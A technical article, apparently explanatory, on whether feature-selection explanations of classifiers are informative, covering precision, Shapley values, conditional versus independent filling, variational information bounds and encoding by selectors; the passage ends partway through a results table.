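# Guaranteeing that an explanation is informative without modelling the data distribution

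## What it means for a selected feature to be informative

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might assign a photograph to a breed of dog, or a census record to an income bracket. Many classifiers are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and people can learn very little from their parameters about why a particular input got its answer. A common remedy is to explain individual answers by feature selection, where an explanation method marks a small part of the input, such as a patch of pixels or a few columns of a table, and offers it as the reason for the answer.

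*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses this approach to explain why an image network labelled a photograph "beagle". The method cuts the photograph into patches, keeps a few that cover parts of the dog, and lays other pictures over the rest. In some of the composites the dog appears underwater, in the sky or on a human body, and the network still predicts "beagle" with more than 90 per cent confidence.

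*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) applied the same method to the Adult dataset, a table of US census records. For one record, a married 38-year-old farm worker with a high-school education who works 50 hours a week, the classifier predicted an income of at most $50,000. The explanation had three conditions: an education score of at most 9, no capital gains, and a survey weight of at most 116,736.

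Both explanations imply that other inputs sharing the marked part should mostly get the same answer. Anyone with the data can check this for the census record. The test set holds 1,690 records that meet all three conditions, and the classifier put 1,655 of them, or 98 per cent, in the lower bracket. The beagle explanation can't be checked this way, because no other photograph has exactly those pixels in those places.

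### Features, selectors and precision

In this literature, a *feature* is a part of one input together with its values, such as forty particular pixels and their brightnesses, or "education: high school" plus "capital gains: zero". Much of machine learning instead uses the word for a whole column of the data. Another input contains the feature if it has the same values in the same places. Conditions on census data, as in the second example, fix ranges instead of exact values, but the definitions carry over. A *mask* records which parts of an input stay visible. A *feature selector* is any rule, search procedure or network that picks one feature from each input.

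The *precision* of a feature is the probability that another input containing it has the same class as the input it came from. Write c(x) for the class of an input x, and M(y) for the feature that the selector M picks from the input y. Then

precision of M(y) = P( c(x) = c(y) | x contains M(y) ),

where x is a fresh draw from the data. The 98 per cent above is an estimate of this number. Ribeiro and colleagues also defined *coverage*, the probability that a random input contains the feature in the first place. *Average precision* is the mean of the precision over all inputs y, each with its own selected feature. The quantity has other names. Dasgupta and colleagues call it global sufficiency, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) builds its "δ-sufficient reasons" from the same conditional probability, requiring it to be at least δ for one input or on average over all of them.

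A high average precision limits how many inputs can have a selected feature with low precision. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses Markov's inequality to show that if the average precision is P, then at least a share 1 − (1 − P)/δ of inputs have a selected feature with precision of at least 1 − δ. With an average of 0.98, at least 80 per cent of inputs get a feature whose precision is 0.9 or better. With an average of 0.9, the bound is zero, so it guarantees nothing about how many features reach 0.9.

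"Class" can mean two things in these formulas. Ribeiro and colleagues and Dasgupta and colleagues use it for the classifier's output, so precision measures how well the feature accounts for the classifier's behaviour. In Wäldchen and colleagues' work it is the true label, and precision measures how much evidence the feature gives about the input's true class. The mathematics is the same, and an auditor can switch from one reading to the other by treating a system's past decisions as the labels.

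A feature can have high precision without being informative. As *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes, a feature that includes the entire input has a precision of 1, so precision is meaningful only alongside a limit on the feature's size. Even a feature that includes the entire input can have a precision below 1 if inputs vary in length and "contains" means "occurs anywhere in". *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the review "great", which also occurs inside "not great". The paper reports that 14 per cent of the molecules in MUTAG, a dataset that labels molecules by whether they cause mutations, sit whole inside a molecule with the opposite label. Nine of the ten datasets it examines contain such cases. The problem does not arise for tables or for images of fixed resolution.

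A precise feature can also include parts that add no information. The farm worker's explanation includes the survey weight, a column that Wäldchen and colleagues removed from the same census data before their own experiments because they judged that it holds no meaningful information.

### From precision to bits

Guarantees in this field usually come in units of information. The *entropy* of the class, H(class), is the uncertainty about the class before one has seen anything of the input. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p it equals the *binary entropy*

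Hb(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 when one class is certain. Learning that the input contains a feature z changes the probabilities and therefore the entropy. Wäldchen and colleagues take the difference as the information that z carries about the class:

information of z = H(class) − H(class | x contains z).

They call this mutual information, but the name can mislead because this measure covers only the inputs that contain z and can be negative. Textbook mutual information between the class and the presence of z averages over inputs with and without z, and it is never negative, as Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) points out.

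Suppose 90 per cent of inputs belong to class A and 10 per cent to class B, so the entropy of the class is 0.47 bits. One input in ten contains z, and these inputs split evenly between A and B. Seeing z therefore makes the two classes equally likely and raises the entropy to 1 bit, so the measure gives 0.47 − 1 = −0.53 bits. Standard mutual information gives +0.09 bits because it also averages over inputs without z, for which A is slightly more certain. With balanced classes the measure cannot be negative, since the entropy starts at its maximum of 1 bit.

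The condition "x contains z" is also weaker than "the selector picked z from x". In the census example, the selector gave the three-condition explanation to only 53 test records, and the classifier put all 53 in the lower bracket. Of all 1,690 records that meet the conditions, it put 98 per cent there. The gap is wider for an explanation of the same farm worker with fewer conditions. The classifier put all 2,364 records that received this explanation in the lower bracket, compared with 7,049 of the 7,438 that satisfy it, or 95 per cent. Conditioning on the selector's choice makes a feature look more informative than it is. It would also let a feature count as informative because of *encoding*, in which a selector signals the class through its choice of feature and the content of the feature hardly matters.

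For two classes, precision converts into information in two steps. Take one selected feature M(y) with precision p. Among the inputs that contain it, a share p has the class of y and a share 1 − p has the other class, so the remaining entropy is exactly Hb(p). Now average over all inputs y. The graph of Hb is concave, meaning that it bulges upwards, and Jensen's inequality states that for such a function the average of the values is at most the value at the average. Hence the average remaining entropy is at most Hb(average precision), and

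average information ≥ H(class) − Hb(average precision).

The inequality gives a conservative estimate. Suppose the classes are balanced, so that H(class) is 1 bit, and half the selected features have precision 1 while the other half have precision 0.8. The average precision is 0.9, so the formula guarantees 0.53 bits, while the true average information is 0.64 bits.

| Average precision | Uncertainty left, at most (bits) | Information, at least (bits) |
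| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A small drop in precision loses much more information when precision is near 1 than when it is near 0.5. Going from 1 to 0.98 loses 0.14 bits, whereas going from 0.52 to 0.5 loses about a thousandth of a bit. The slope of the curve is infinite at 1, so Wäldchen and colleagues state their results as bounds on average precision.

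A lower bound on average precision guarantees no information if it is below 0.5, because the actual average precision could be exactly 0.5, where the information can be zero. A selector that hides the entire input already reaches 0.5 when the classes are balanced. Putting 0.4 into the formula gives 0.03 bits because Hb is symmetric around 0.5. If a feature has precision 0.4, six in ten of the inputs that contain it belong to the opposite class, so the feature would still be informative. But those 0.03 bits are not guaranteed when 0.4 is only a lower bound.

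Unbalanced classes raise the threshold to the share of the larger class. With a 90–10 split, hiding everything gives an average precision of 0.82, and the formula guarantees information only when average precision exceeds 0.9. If three quarters of the records in a census table fall in the lower bracket, a feature with precision 0.98 for that bracket provides 0.67 bits, compared with 0.86 for an even split.

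### Why counting fails

Precision depends on the *conditional distribution*, which is how the rest of the input varies among all inputs that contain the feature. The obvious way to learn about this distribution is to collect the inputs in a dataset that contain the feature and count their classes. This worked for the census table, and it barely works for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Wäldchen and colleagues show a feature selected from a "4" that 13 images share, all of them fours, and one selected from a "2" that 16 images share, all of them twos. But these samples are small, so even 13 out of 13 rules out only precisions below about 0.8 at the usual 95 per cent confidence.

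Counting the datapoints that contain a feature fails on richer data, because almost none share the same feature. Thirty black-or-white pixels can form about a billion patterns, and MNIST has only 70,000 images. Neighbouring pixels agree so often that far fewer patterns occur in practice, so counting still works for simple digits. Colour photographs and paragraphs of text repeat much less. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that a feature large enough to indicate the class will in all likelihood appear only once in the dataset. Small features recur, but they are usually poor evidence of the class.

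Dasgupta and colleagues tested an estimator of average precision under these conditions. For each input in a sample, it finds the other inputs that contain the selected feature and computes the share with the same class. If no other input contains the feature, the score is zero. They ran the estimator on samples of 1,000 film reviews with several selectors. Picking the word with the largest weight in the classifier scored 0.71, and always picking the first word scored 0.48. Highlighting the whole review was the only selector with a true average precision of 1, but it scored lowest, at 0.0, because no two reviews were the same.

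More data helps only in proportion to how often explanations recur. In another experiment, a decision tree with 2,048 leaves served as its own explanation, so the true value was again 1, but the estimate needed 4,300 records to reach even 0.9. The paper also proves that no estimator can work in some cases. Two explanation methods can give identical explanations on every finite sample, with probability 1, even though one has a true average precision of 1 and the other 0.5.

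*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyses how many inputs an auditor needs to check explanations when the auditor's only access to the classifier is a random sample of inputs with its answers and explanations. The number grows roughly in inverse proportion to the smallest coverage among the explanations, so a feature that appears in one input in a million requires about a million inputs. This is a worst-case result, meaning that any auditing method given less data will fail for some classifier and some set of explanations. The paper concludes that an auditor can check Anchors on tables with few columns, but that its coverage on images is far too small.

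Anchors avoids the count by making up the missing inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues estimated precision on samples from a distribution they chose. For text, they replaced the words outside the feature with similar words of the same grammatical type. For images, they used the composites described above, which they admit are "quite unrealistic". The resulting precision equals the precision on real data only if the artificial inputs vary as real ones do. Checking this runs into the original difficulty because, as Wäldchen (2023) observes in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, the comparison would need many real samples for each of many features, more than even the largest datasets supply.

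Researchers have responded in three ways. The most direct is to model the conditional distribution as well as possible, usually with a generative network that fills in the hidden part of the input. They then use the completions to compute precision or a related measure such as Shapley values, which divide the credit for an answer among the parts of the input. Others avoid modelling the distribution and measure how accurately a predictor names the class when it sees only the selected features, but a selector can pass this test by encoding the class in its choice of features. The Merlin-Arthur classifier adds a second selector that tries to mislead the predictor, which makes it possible to derive a lower bound on average precision from two measurable error rates.

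## The case for modelling the data: Shapley values and information-based attribution

A classifier needs a complete input, so it has no output for a photograph with half its pixels hidden. Researchers who favour modelling the data define the value of such a partial input as the average output over all inputs that share the visible part. The classifier and the data determine this average, so nobody has to choose a grey background or a set of replacement pictures. The average may be hard to estimate, but these researchers see that as a reason to build better estimators.

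### The characteristic function

Split an input x into n components, such as single pixels or the columns of a table. For a set S of visible components, define

v(S) = E[ f(x′) | x′ agrees with x on S ],

where f is the classifier's output and x′ is a fresh draw from the data. Game theorists call a function that assigns a number to every subset a *characteristic function*. Precision is a special case. If f(x′) is 1 when x′ gets the same class as x and 0 otherwise, then v(S) is the precision of the feature that consists of the components in S. Anyone who could compute v accurately would know how informative every feature is.

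There are good reasons to prefer this average to other ways of handling hidden components. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, point out that v(S) is the guess at f(x) with the least squared error for someone who sees only the components in S. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, add that two classifiers with the same outputs on all realistic inputs get the same v, because the average uses only those inputs. They also show that if f gives the true class probabilities, v(S) is the true probability of the class given the visible part, so the definition works whether "class" means the classifier's output or the true label.

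### Shapley values

Many users want a score for each component instead of a value for each subset. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the earnings of a team among its members, turns v into such scores. Reveal the components one at a time in a random order, and record how much v changes when component i appears. The Shapley value of i is the average change over all orders:

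φᵢ = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output. Components that make equal contributions to every subset get equal scores, and a component that never changes v gets zero. When two games are added together, each component's score is the sum of its scores in the two games. No other scoring rule has all of these properties.

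Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several existing explanation methods under this scheme and named the resulting scores SHAP values. They defined v by the conditional average above, but to compute it they assumed that the components are independent. Under this assumption, their widely used algorithm, Kernel SHAP, fills the hidden components with values from random training records, regardless of the values of the visible ones. It also fits a weighted regression to a sample of the subsets instead of going through all 2ⁿ, which would be about 268 million for 28 columns.

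The two ways of filling can give different answers even for a function of two bits. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which returns the first bit. In the data the two bits are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. The calculation for the input (1, 1) is as follows.

| | Conditional filling | Independent filling |
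| --- | --- | --- |
| v(nothing visible) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v(first bit visible) | 1 | 1 |
| v(second bit visible) | 1 | 1/2 |
| v(both visible) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the first bit | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of the second bit | 1/4 | 0 |

With conditional filling, whichever bit appears first raises v from 1/2 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each bit gets half the credit. With independent filling, the first bit stays random even when the second is visible, so the average includes f(0, 1), the output for an input that never occurs, and the second bit gets no credit.

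The uniqueness theorem can't settle which column is right, because it takes v as given. Janzing and colleagues explain that the rule assigning zero to a component without influence refers to influence on v. Under conditional filling, the second bit influences v even though it doesn't influence f.

### Which filling is right?

Janzing and colleagues argue for independent filling on causal grounds. Observing that x₂ is 1 gives us information about x₁, but setting x₂ to 1 does not change x₁. They say an explanation of a program should describe what happens when someone sets its inputs. The relevant causes are the numbers that enter the program, however the corresponding attributes are related in the outside world. Setting the components in S leaves the others unchanged, so the right average is over the usual joint distribution of the others, ignoring the visible part. Kernel SHAP computes this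 average. On their account, Lundberg and Lee's software was therefore right but its theoretical justification was wrong, and researchers who tried to improve it with conditional filling were making it worse.

Aas and colleagues, who were among those researchers, replaced the independence assumption in Kernel SHAP with several estimates of the conditional distribution. One fits a multivariate Gaussian to the data. Another keeps the observed distribution of each column and uses a Gaussian only for the dependence between columns. A third gives training records more weight the more closely they match the visible columns. The weighting worked well when few columns were visible but fell behind the Gaussian methods when there were more, because fewer records come close to matching many columns at once. Counting matching inputs fails for the same reason. They therefore also tried combining the methods,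 using weighting for up to three visible columns and a Gaussian beyond that.

In a simulation with ten columns and skewed data, Kernel SHAP's scores were off by 1.18 on average and the combined method's by 0.20. With three Gaussian columns, Kernel SHAP did worse than all the alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The paper also explains a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 columns of bank-account data, sorted into twelve groups. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most according to the combined method and lowered it most according to Kernel SHAP.

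These simulations do not refute the causal argument, because Aas and colleagues computed the "true" scores from the conditional definition. The experiments by Janzing and colleagues have the opposite bias. They used linear functions and defined a column's correct score as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Lundberg and Lee had already derived this expression as the SHAP value of a linear function under independence. Independent filling came closer to these scores than the conditional method did.

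A synthetic test by Frye and colleagues is a more neutral comparison. They generated 10,000 records with 20 columns, each a noisy reading of the same hidden binary variable. In 1 per cent of the records, the first five columns reflected the opposite value, and an algorithm learned to flag these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five columns the highest scores. Independent filling failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was almost no noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional filling made far fewer mistakes. Independent filling failed because mixing columns from different records creates new outliers, so the algorithm was responding to contradictions that the explanation method had introduced.

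In the same paper, Frye and colleagues question whether independent filling measures what a classifier uses. A neural network has not been trained on the unrealistic inputs it creates, so its outputs for them may be erratic and can be changed without affecting real cases. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census records, then fine-tuned it so that switching the recorded sex made little difference to the output. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5 per cent of the data and was just as accurate. Yet the score for sex dropped to zero with independent filling, while the two networks got similar explanations with conditional filling. Deliberate attacks on SHAP exploit this weakness of independent filling.

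The argument continues, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) claims in its subtitle that "Measuring Multivariate Feature Importance Needs Causal Context". Much of the disagreement arises because people are asking two different questions. Finding out what would happen if a loan applicant's file contained a different number requires intervening on the input, while finding out how much a feature reveals about the class requires the conditional average. In the two-bit example, every input with a 1 in second place has output 1, so that feature has a precision of 1, but independent filling would give 0.5. Conditional filling is therefore the right target for measuring informativeness, although it can rate a feature as fully informative about an output that the classifier computed from something else.

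### From Shapley values to bits

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects Shapley values to information. Its method, SAGE, scores columns over a whole dataset. In SAGE, v(S) is how much knowing the columns in S reduces the classifier's average loss, compared with always giving the mean prediction. If the loss is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, and the classifier gives the true class probabilities, then v(S) is the mutual information between the class and the columns in S. This is because the average loss with those columns known is the entropy of the class given those columns.

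Revealing one more column i adds the *conditional mutual information*

I(class; Xᵢ | X_S) = H(class | X_S) − H(class | X_S, Xᵢ),

which is the further reduction in uncertainty from column i when the columns in S are already known. The SAGE value of a column is the average of this quantity over all S, with the Shapley weights. If the class in the two-bit example is the common value of the bits, either bit provides 1 bit of information when it comes first and none when it comes second. Each therefore gets half a bit.

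The link to information weakens in practice. Covert and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to the right values if it samples hidden columns from the correct conditional distribution, but the version they propose samples them independently. They acknowledge that the scores then reflect less of the information in each column and more of the model's mechanism. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, also notes that SAGE inherits Kernel SHAP's independence problem.

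Choosing the columns with the highest scores also doesn't guarantee an informative selection. The survey cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the Shapley axioms don't make the scores suitable for choosing a subset. For example, suppose that two properties, A and B, determine the class, where A has eight equally likely values, B has two, and every combination is a different class. Columns 1 and 2 both record A, and column 3 records B. Columns 1 and 2 share the 3 bits in A and score 1.5 each, while column 3 scores 1. Keeping the two highest-scoring columns yields 3 bits, but keeping columns 1 and 3 would yield all 4.

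Choosing the components one at a time avoids this mistake. Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, start from a list of questions that a user finds meaningful, such as whether a bird has a yellow belly or what a small patch of an image looks like. Their algorithm, Information Pursuit, repeatedly asks the question q with the largest

I( q(X); class | answers so far )

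until the answers are enough to predict the class. In the example above it would ask for A, then for B, and never for the second copy of A, which offers no further information. The questions and answers then serve as both the explanation and the only evidence for the prediction.

To compute the information in each possible next question, the algorithm needs the distribution of that question's answer among inputs that match all the earlier answers, which is again the missing conditional distribution. Earlier versions of the algorithm assumed that the answers are independent once the class is known. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead trained a variational autoencoder, a generative network that describes each input by a few hidden variables, and assumed independence only once both the class and those variables are known. They estimated the information from samples drawn from the network. On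 several image and text datasets, their explanations were shorter and more predictive of the class than those of two standard attribution methods. However, the algorithm still asked about 199 questions on average to identify the topic of a news item in the HuffPost dataset.

This design also rules out encoding. Each question depends only on the answers so far, so any other input that gives the same answers leads to the same questions. Knowing which questions the algorithm asked therefore adds nothing to knowing the answers, and conditioning on the selector's choice is the same as conditioning on the feature. As long as the stopping rule also depends only on the answers, high accuracy on new data is evidence that the answers are informative. This holds even if the generative network is poor, because a poor network would only make the algorithm ask uninformative questions.

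*Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses this independence from the generative model, which is often intractable for complex tasks, to train a network that picks the most informative question directly. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023) also learns the list of questions. But these systems replace the classifier rather than explain an existing one, and they have to choose every question without access to the rest of the input. A selector that is given the whole photograph could immediately pick the one patch that matters, and the conditional distribution for such a selector is still missing.

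### Shapes from noise and water around ships

Independent filling can produce evidence that was not in the original input. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a completely black image in which the selected pixels are those inside the outline of a cat. Filling the rest with random noise produces a black cat on a noisy background, which a classifier will detect. The cat comes only from the outline of the selection. Correct conditional filling would usually surround the black pixels with more black, and the cat would disappear.

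This also happens with real images. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) examined explanations of a photograph of a bird. An optimiser searched for the smallest set of pixels that preserved the classification when the other pixels were random. All four variants of the optimiser selected pixels in the shape of a bird's head that was not in the photograph. These explanations also scored very well on a common test, which hides the unselected pixels and checks whether the classification stays the same. The test has the same flaw as the optimiser because both replace pixels without regard to the visible ones.

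Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta avoided filling in missing inputs altogether by training neural networks on partial inputs from the start. The networks played Connect Four, in which players drop coloured pieces into a grid and try to get four in a row. During training, the researchers hid the colours of a random share of the pieces, so positions with missing colours became ordinary inputs and the network's output could serve directly as v(S). The game suits this method because many random arrangements of colours are valid positions, whereas random arrangements of pixels are almost never valid images.

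The researchers collected 500 positions in which the network had found a winning move. The three pieces that this move completes into a line of four give a natural standard for the right explanation. Shapley values computed with up to half of the colours hidden ranked at least two of these key pieces at the top in at least 75 per cent of the positions. Extending the calculation to positions with all the colours hidden made the results worse, even for a network trained on such positions. With little information there is no clear best move, and the training gave the network too little reason to spread its probabilities evenly, so its output was often close to random. The paper suggests adding an "I don't know" answer that is penalised less than a wrong one. Even with unrealistic inputs removed, several heuristic methods without any theoretical guarantee found the key pieces more often than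 the Shapley values did.

Generative models avoid the artificial cat because they learn which pixels go together, but this can hide a fault in the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises ships by the water around them. An auditor selects only the ship, and a generative model fills in the rest with water, because ships in its training data are always on water. The classifier then outputs "ship". Wäldchen and colleagues observe that the ship now appears to explain the output, and the reliance on water goes unnoticed. They expect this problem whenever the classifier and the generative model are trained on the same dataset, because both can learn the same accidental correlations.

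Whether the generative model is wrong here depends on how often ships are on water outside the dataset. Suppose that 99 per cent of the ships in the dataset are on water, but only 80 per cent of those in the images the classifier will be used on. The precision of the ship feature, estimated with the generative model, is then about 0.99, when the true figure is about 0.8. If 99 per cent of ships are on water in use too, the estimate is correct, because the visible ship does reveal the classifier's output, just as the second bit revealed the first. But the auditor still doesn't know which pixels the classifier relies on, and even a perfect model of the data would not help.

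### The missing error bound

An estimate of precision can support a guarantee only if its error is bounded. Suppose that, among inputs containing a given feature, the generative model's probability for any event is within τ of the true probability. The estimated precision is then off by at most τ. An estimate of 0.95 with τ = 0.05 would guarantee a precision of at least 0.9.

A generative model can be accurate overall and still have a large τ for a particular feature. If a feature occurs in one input in a million, a model can assign the wrong class to every input containing it and remain within one part in a million of the true distribution. Wäldchen wrote in 2023 that there was no known way to bound how closely such models match the true conditional distribution, and Wäldchen and colleagues repeated the point in 2024.

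Estimates of v itself can be partly checked, though. Frye and colleagues take the squared difference between the estimate of v(S) and the classifier's output f(x) on the full input, and average it over new inputs and random choices of S. The true v gives the lowest possible average, which is above zero because the visible part does not fully determine the output. They use this measure to compare independent filling, a variational autoencoder, and a *surrogate*, a network that sees only the visible components and learns to predict the classifier's output on the full input.

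| Dataset | Independent filling | Generative model | Surrogate | Lowest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| MNIST digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

The surrogate did best on every dataset and needed about a tenth as many classifier evaluations as the generative model. The lowest possible value is known only for the drug data, where the researchers could count matching records because there are just ten yes-or-no columns.

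A method's excess over the minimum equals the average squared error of its estimate of v. On the drug data, this gives a typical error of about 0.02 for the surrogate, 0.10 for the generative model and 0.14 for independent filling. Where the minimum is unknown, the method's whole figure is still an upper limit on the average squared error, so the surrogate's typical error on MNIST is at most 0.11.

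That limit holds for random choices of S. A feature selector searches for features with a high estimated value, so it tends to find features whose value is overestimated. Suppose a surrogate is exact for 999 masks in every 1,000 and gives 1 instead of 0 for the other. Its average squared error is 0.001, but a selector that maximizes the estimated value may choose the faulty mask every time.

Measuring the error on the selected features does not solve the problem either. A surrogate trained on the selector's masks learns the average output over the inputs for which the selector would pick this feature. As in the census example, this average can differ from the average over all inputs that contain the feature, and the difference can be large when there is encoding.

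## The case for testing a predictor on the selected features

The surrogate that did best in the comparison above predicts the answer directly from the visible part of an input. Another group of researchers bases the explanation on such a predictor. They train it together with a selector, give it only the features that the selector picks, and measure how often it predicts the right class on new data. If it is usually right, they argue, the features must be informative, because the predictor saw nothing else. On this view, nobody needs to know how the rest of the input varies.

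### A bound that holds for any predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks in this way on text. The first picks a few fragments of a review, called a *rationale*, and the second makes its prediction from the rationale alone. The training data doesn't mark the right fragments, but the training objective favours rationales that are short and coherent and still allow a good prediction. The rationales matched passages that people had marked by hand much better than those from a method based on attention weights.

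Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, restated the goal in terms of information. Their method, L2X, looks for the selector M that maximises the mutual information between the class and the selected feature, with a fixed number of visible components. The "class" here is the output of the model they want to explain. This is textbook mutual information, averaged over everything the selector might pick:

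I(class; M(x)) = H(class) − H(class | M(x)).

The last term depends on the true probabilities p(class | M(x)), which are unknown. L2X replaces them with the output of a predictor q. The predictor's average loss is

E[ −log₂ q(class | M(x)) ] = H(class | M(x)) + E[ KL(p ‖ q) ],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. Jensen's inequality implies that it is never negative, so

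I(class; M(x)) ≥ H(class) + E[ log₂ q(class | M(x)) ].

This is a *variational bound*. It holds for every q, and training adjusts q to make it as tight as possible. Suppose the two classes are balanced. For each input, the predictor gives one class a probability of 0.9, and that class is correct nine times in ten. The right-hand side is then 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.53 bits. Anyone with held-out data can estimate this figure by averaging the loss, subject to sampling error.

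A poor predictor weakens the variational bound but never makes it false, whereas an error in a generative model can push an estimate of precision up or down by an unknown amount. Once trained, Chen and colleagues' L2X is also faster than Kernel SHAP, because it explains an input with a single pass through the selector instead of thousands of evaluations of the original model.

A low value of the bound proves little, because the predictor may be too weak to use the information. An encrypted message can contain everything about an enemy's plans and still be useless to an interceptor without the key. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this case to motivate a measure relative to a family V of predictors that someone could actually run. Their *predictive V-information* is

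I_V(M(x) → class) = H_V(class) − H_V(class | M(x)),

where H_V(class | M(x)) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V achieves when it sees the feature, and H_V(class) is the lowest without it. If V contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family that can at least state the class frequencies, it is the highest value that the variational bound can reach.

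Unlike ordinary information, V-information increases when a message is decrypted, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out. The same paper describes a version for single inputs, which is negative when the predictor would have done better without the input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies V-information to the internal states of networks, which may encode a class too nonlinearly for a simple predictor to use. A limited family of predictors is arguably the right standard for explanations, since the person reading them is limited too.

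### What the predictor actually receives

Suppose images of classes A and B are equally common, and the top-left and bottom-right pixels are black in every image. A selector with access to the whole image shows the top-left pixel if the class is A and the bottom-right pixel if it is B. The predictor uses the visible pixel's position to classify every image correctly. The bound therefore gives 1 + log₂ 1 = 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. But every image contains both features, so the images that contain either one are still evenly split between the classes. Each feature therefore has a precision of 0.5 and carries 0 bits of information about the class.

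There is no mistake in the bound. M(x) includes the position of the pixel as well as its value, and the selector chose the position after seeing the entire image. The information splits into two parts,

I(class; M(x)) = I(class; mask) + I(class; visible values | mask),

of which the first is 1 bit here and the second is 0. Held-out data can't expose the problem, because the selector uses the same code on new images. A smaller V doesn't help much either, since even a linear predictor can read this code.

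Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) identified this problem in rationale extraction in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* and called it *degeneration*. In their toy example, the selector shows the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other. It could also highlight full stops in positive reviews and commas in negative ones. They also found degenerate rationales in trained systems. One reviewer complained that a beer looked "like swamp water", and a selector given the predicted label as an extra input picked ". looks", "no" and "no" from the review.

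Such encoding can be the best strategy under the training objective. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) analyse methods that train the selector and predictor together and penalise every additional visible component. They prove that if the input determines the class, and there are at least as many components as classes, the optimal selector shows at most one component. One is enough for MNIST digits because the choice of one pixel out of 784 can convey up to 9.6 bits, and identifying the digit takes only 3.3. When the class is uncertain, the choice of mask can also convey the class probabilities. Better optimisation therefore makes the explanations worse. On MNIST, L2X classified digits with 96 per cent accuracy from a single pixel.

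Separate training does not rule out encoding. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) examined masks from common attribution methods on artificial datasets with known logical rules, and retrained networks on the masked inputs. Several methods, including Kernel SHAP, rarely passed information through the mask on simple rules, but on some more entangled rules the masks did so consistently, and the retrained networks learned to use it.

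### Testing what the selector leaves out

Yu and colleagues proposed adding a third network, the *complement predictor*, to prevent degeneration. It predicts the class from everything the selector leaves out, and the selector is penalized if that prediction succeeds. In the first-word, last-word example, the real evidence stays in the leftover text, so the complement predictor does well and the selector has to change. The paper proves that a selection is optimal under the new objective if it is compact, suffices to predict the class, and makes the complement predictor perform sufficiently worse than the main one.

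These conditions still don't make the features informative. Wäldchen and colleagues' counterexample uses negation, and four equally common reviews reproduce it: "The film was very good", "The film was very bad", and the same two with "not" in place of "very". For a review with "very", the selector shows only the adjective. For a review with "not", it shows the adjective and the word "The". The predictor treats "The" as a signal to reverse the adjective and is always right. But "good" occurs in one positive and one negative review, and so do "The" and "good" together, so both features carry 0 bits of information about the label. The leftover words are either "The film was very" or "film was not". Each occurs once with each label, so the complement predictor can only guess. Wäldchen and colleagues don't claim that this is likely in practice, but any guarantee would have to exclude it.

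### Training the evaluator on random masks

Jethani and colleagues instead train their predictor, EVAL-X, on inputs in which each component is visible with probability one half, whatever the input contains. The mask therefore carries no information about the class, and EVAL-X has to rely on the visible values. With perfect training, its output for any feature z would be the true P(class | x contains z). In the example of the two black pixels, a black top-left pixel would be visible equally often in both classes, so EVAL-X would output 0.5 and the bound would fall to 1 + log₂ 0.5 = 0 bits.

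A perfect evaluator would solve the whole problem, because the probability it assigns to the class of y given M(y) is the precision of that feature, and the mean of this probability over all inputs is the average precision. REAL-X uses the same idea to produce explanations. It trains a predictor on random masks, then rewards a selector for finding small features from which this predictor predicts the right class. The predictor never adapts to the selector's masks, so the two cannot learn a shared code.

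The researchers compared REAL-X with L2X and two other methods that train both networks together: INVASE, which varies the number of visible components from input to input, and BASE-X, a control that copies REAL-X's optimiser. On MNIST, where a network that sees the whole digit reaches 97.8 per cent, the results were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same features |
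| --- | --- | --- |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
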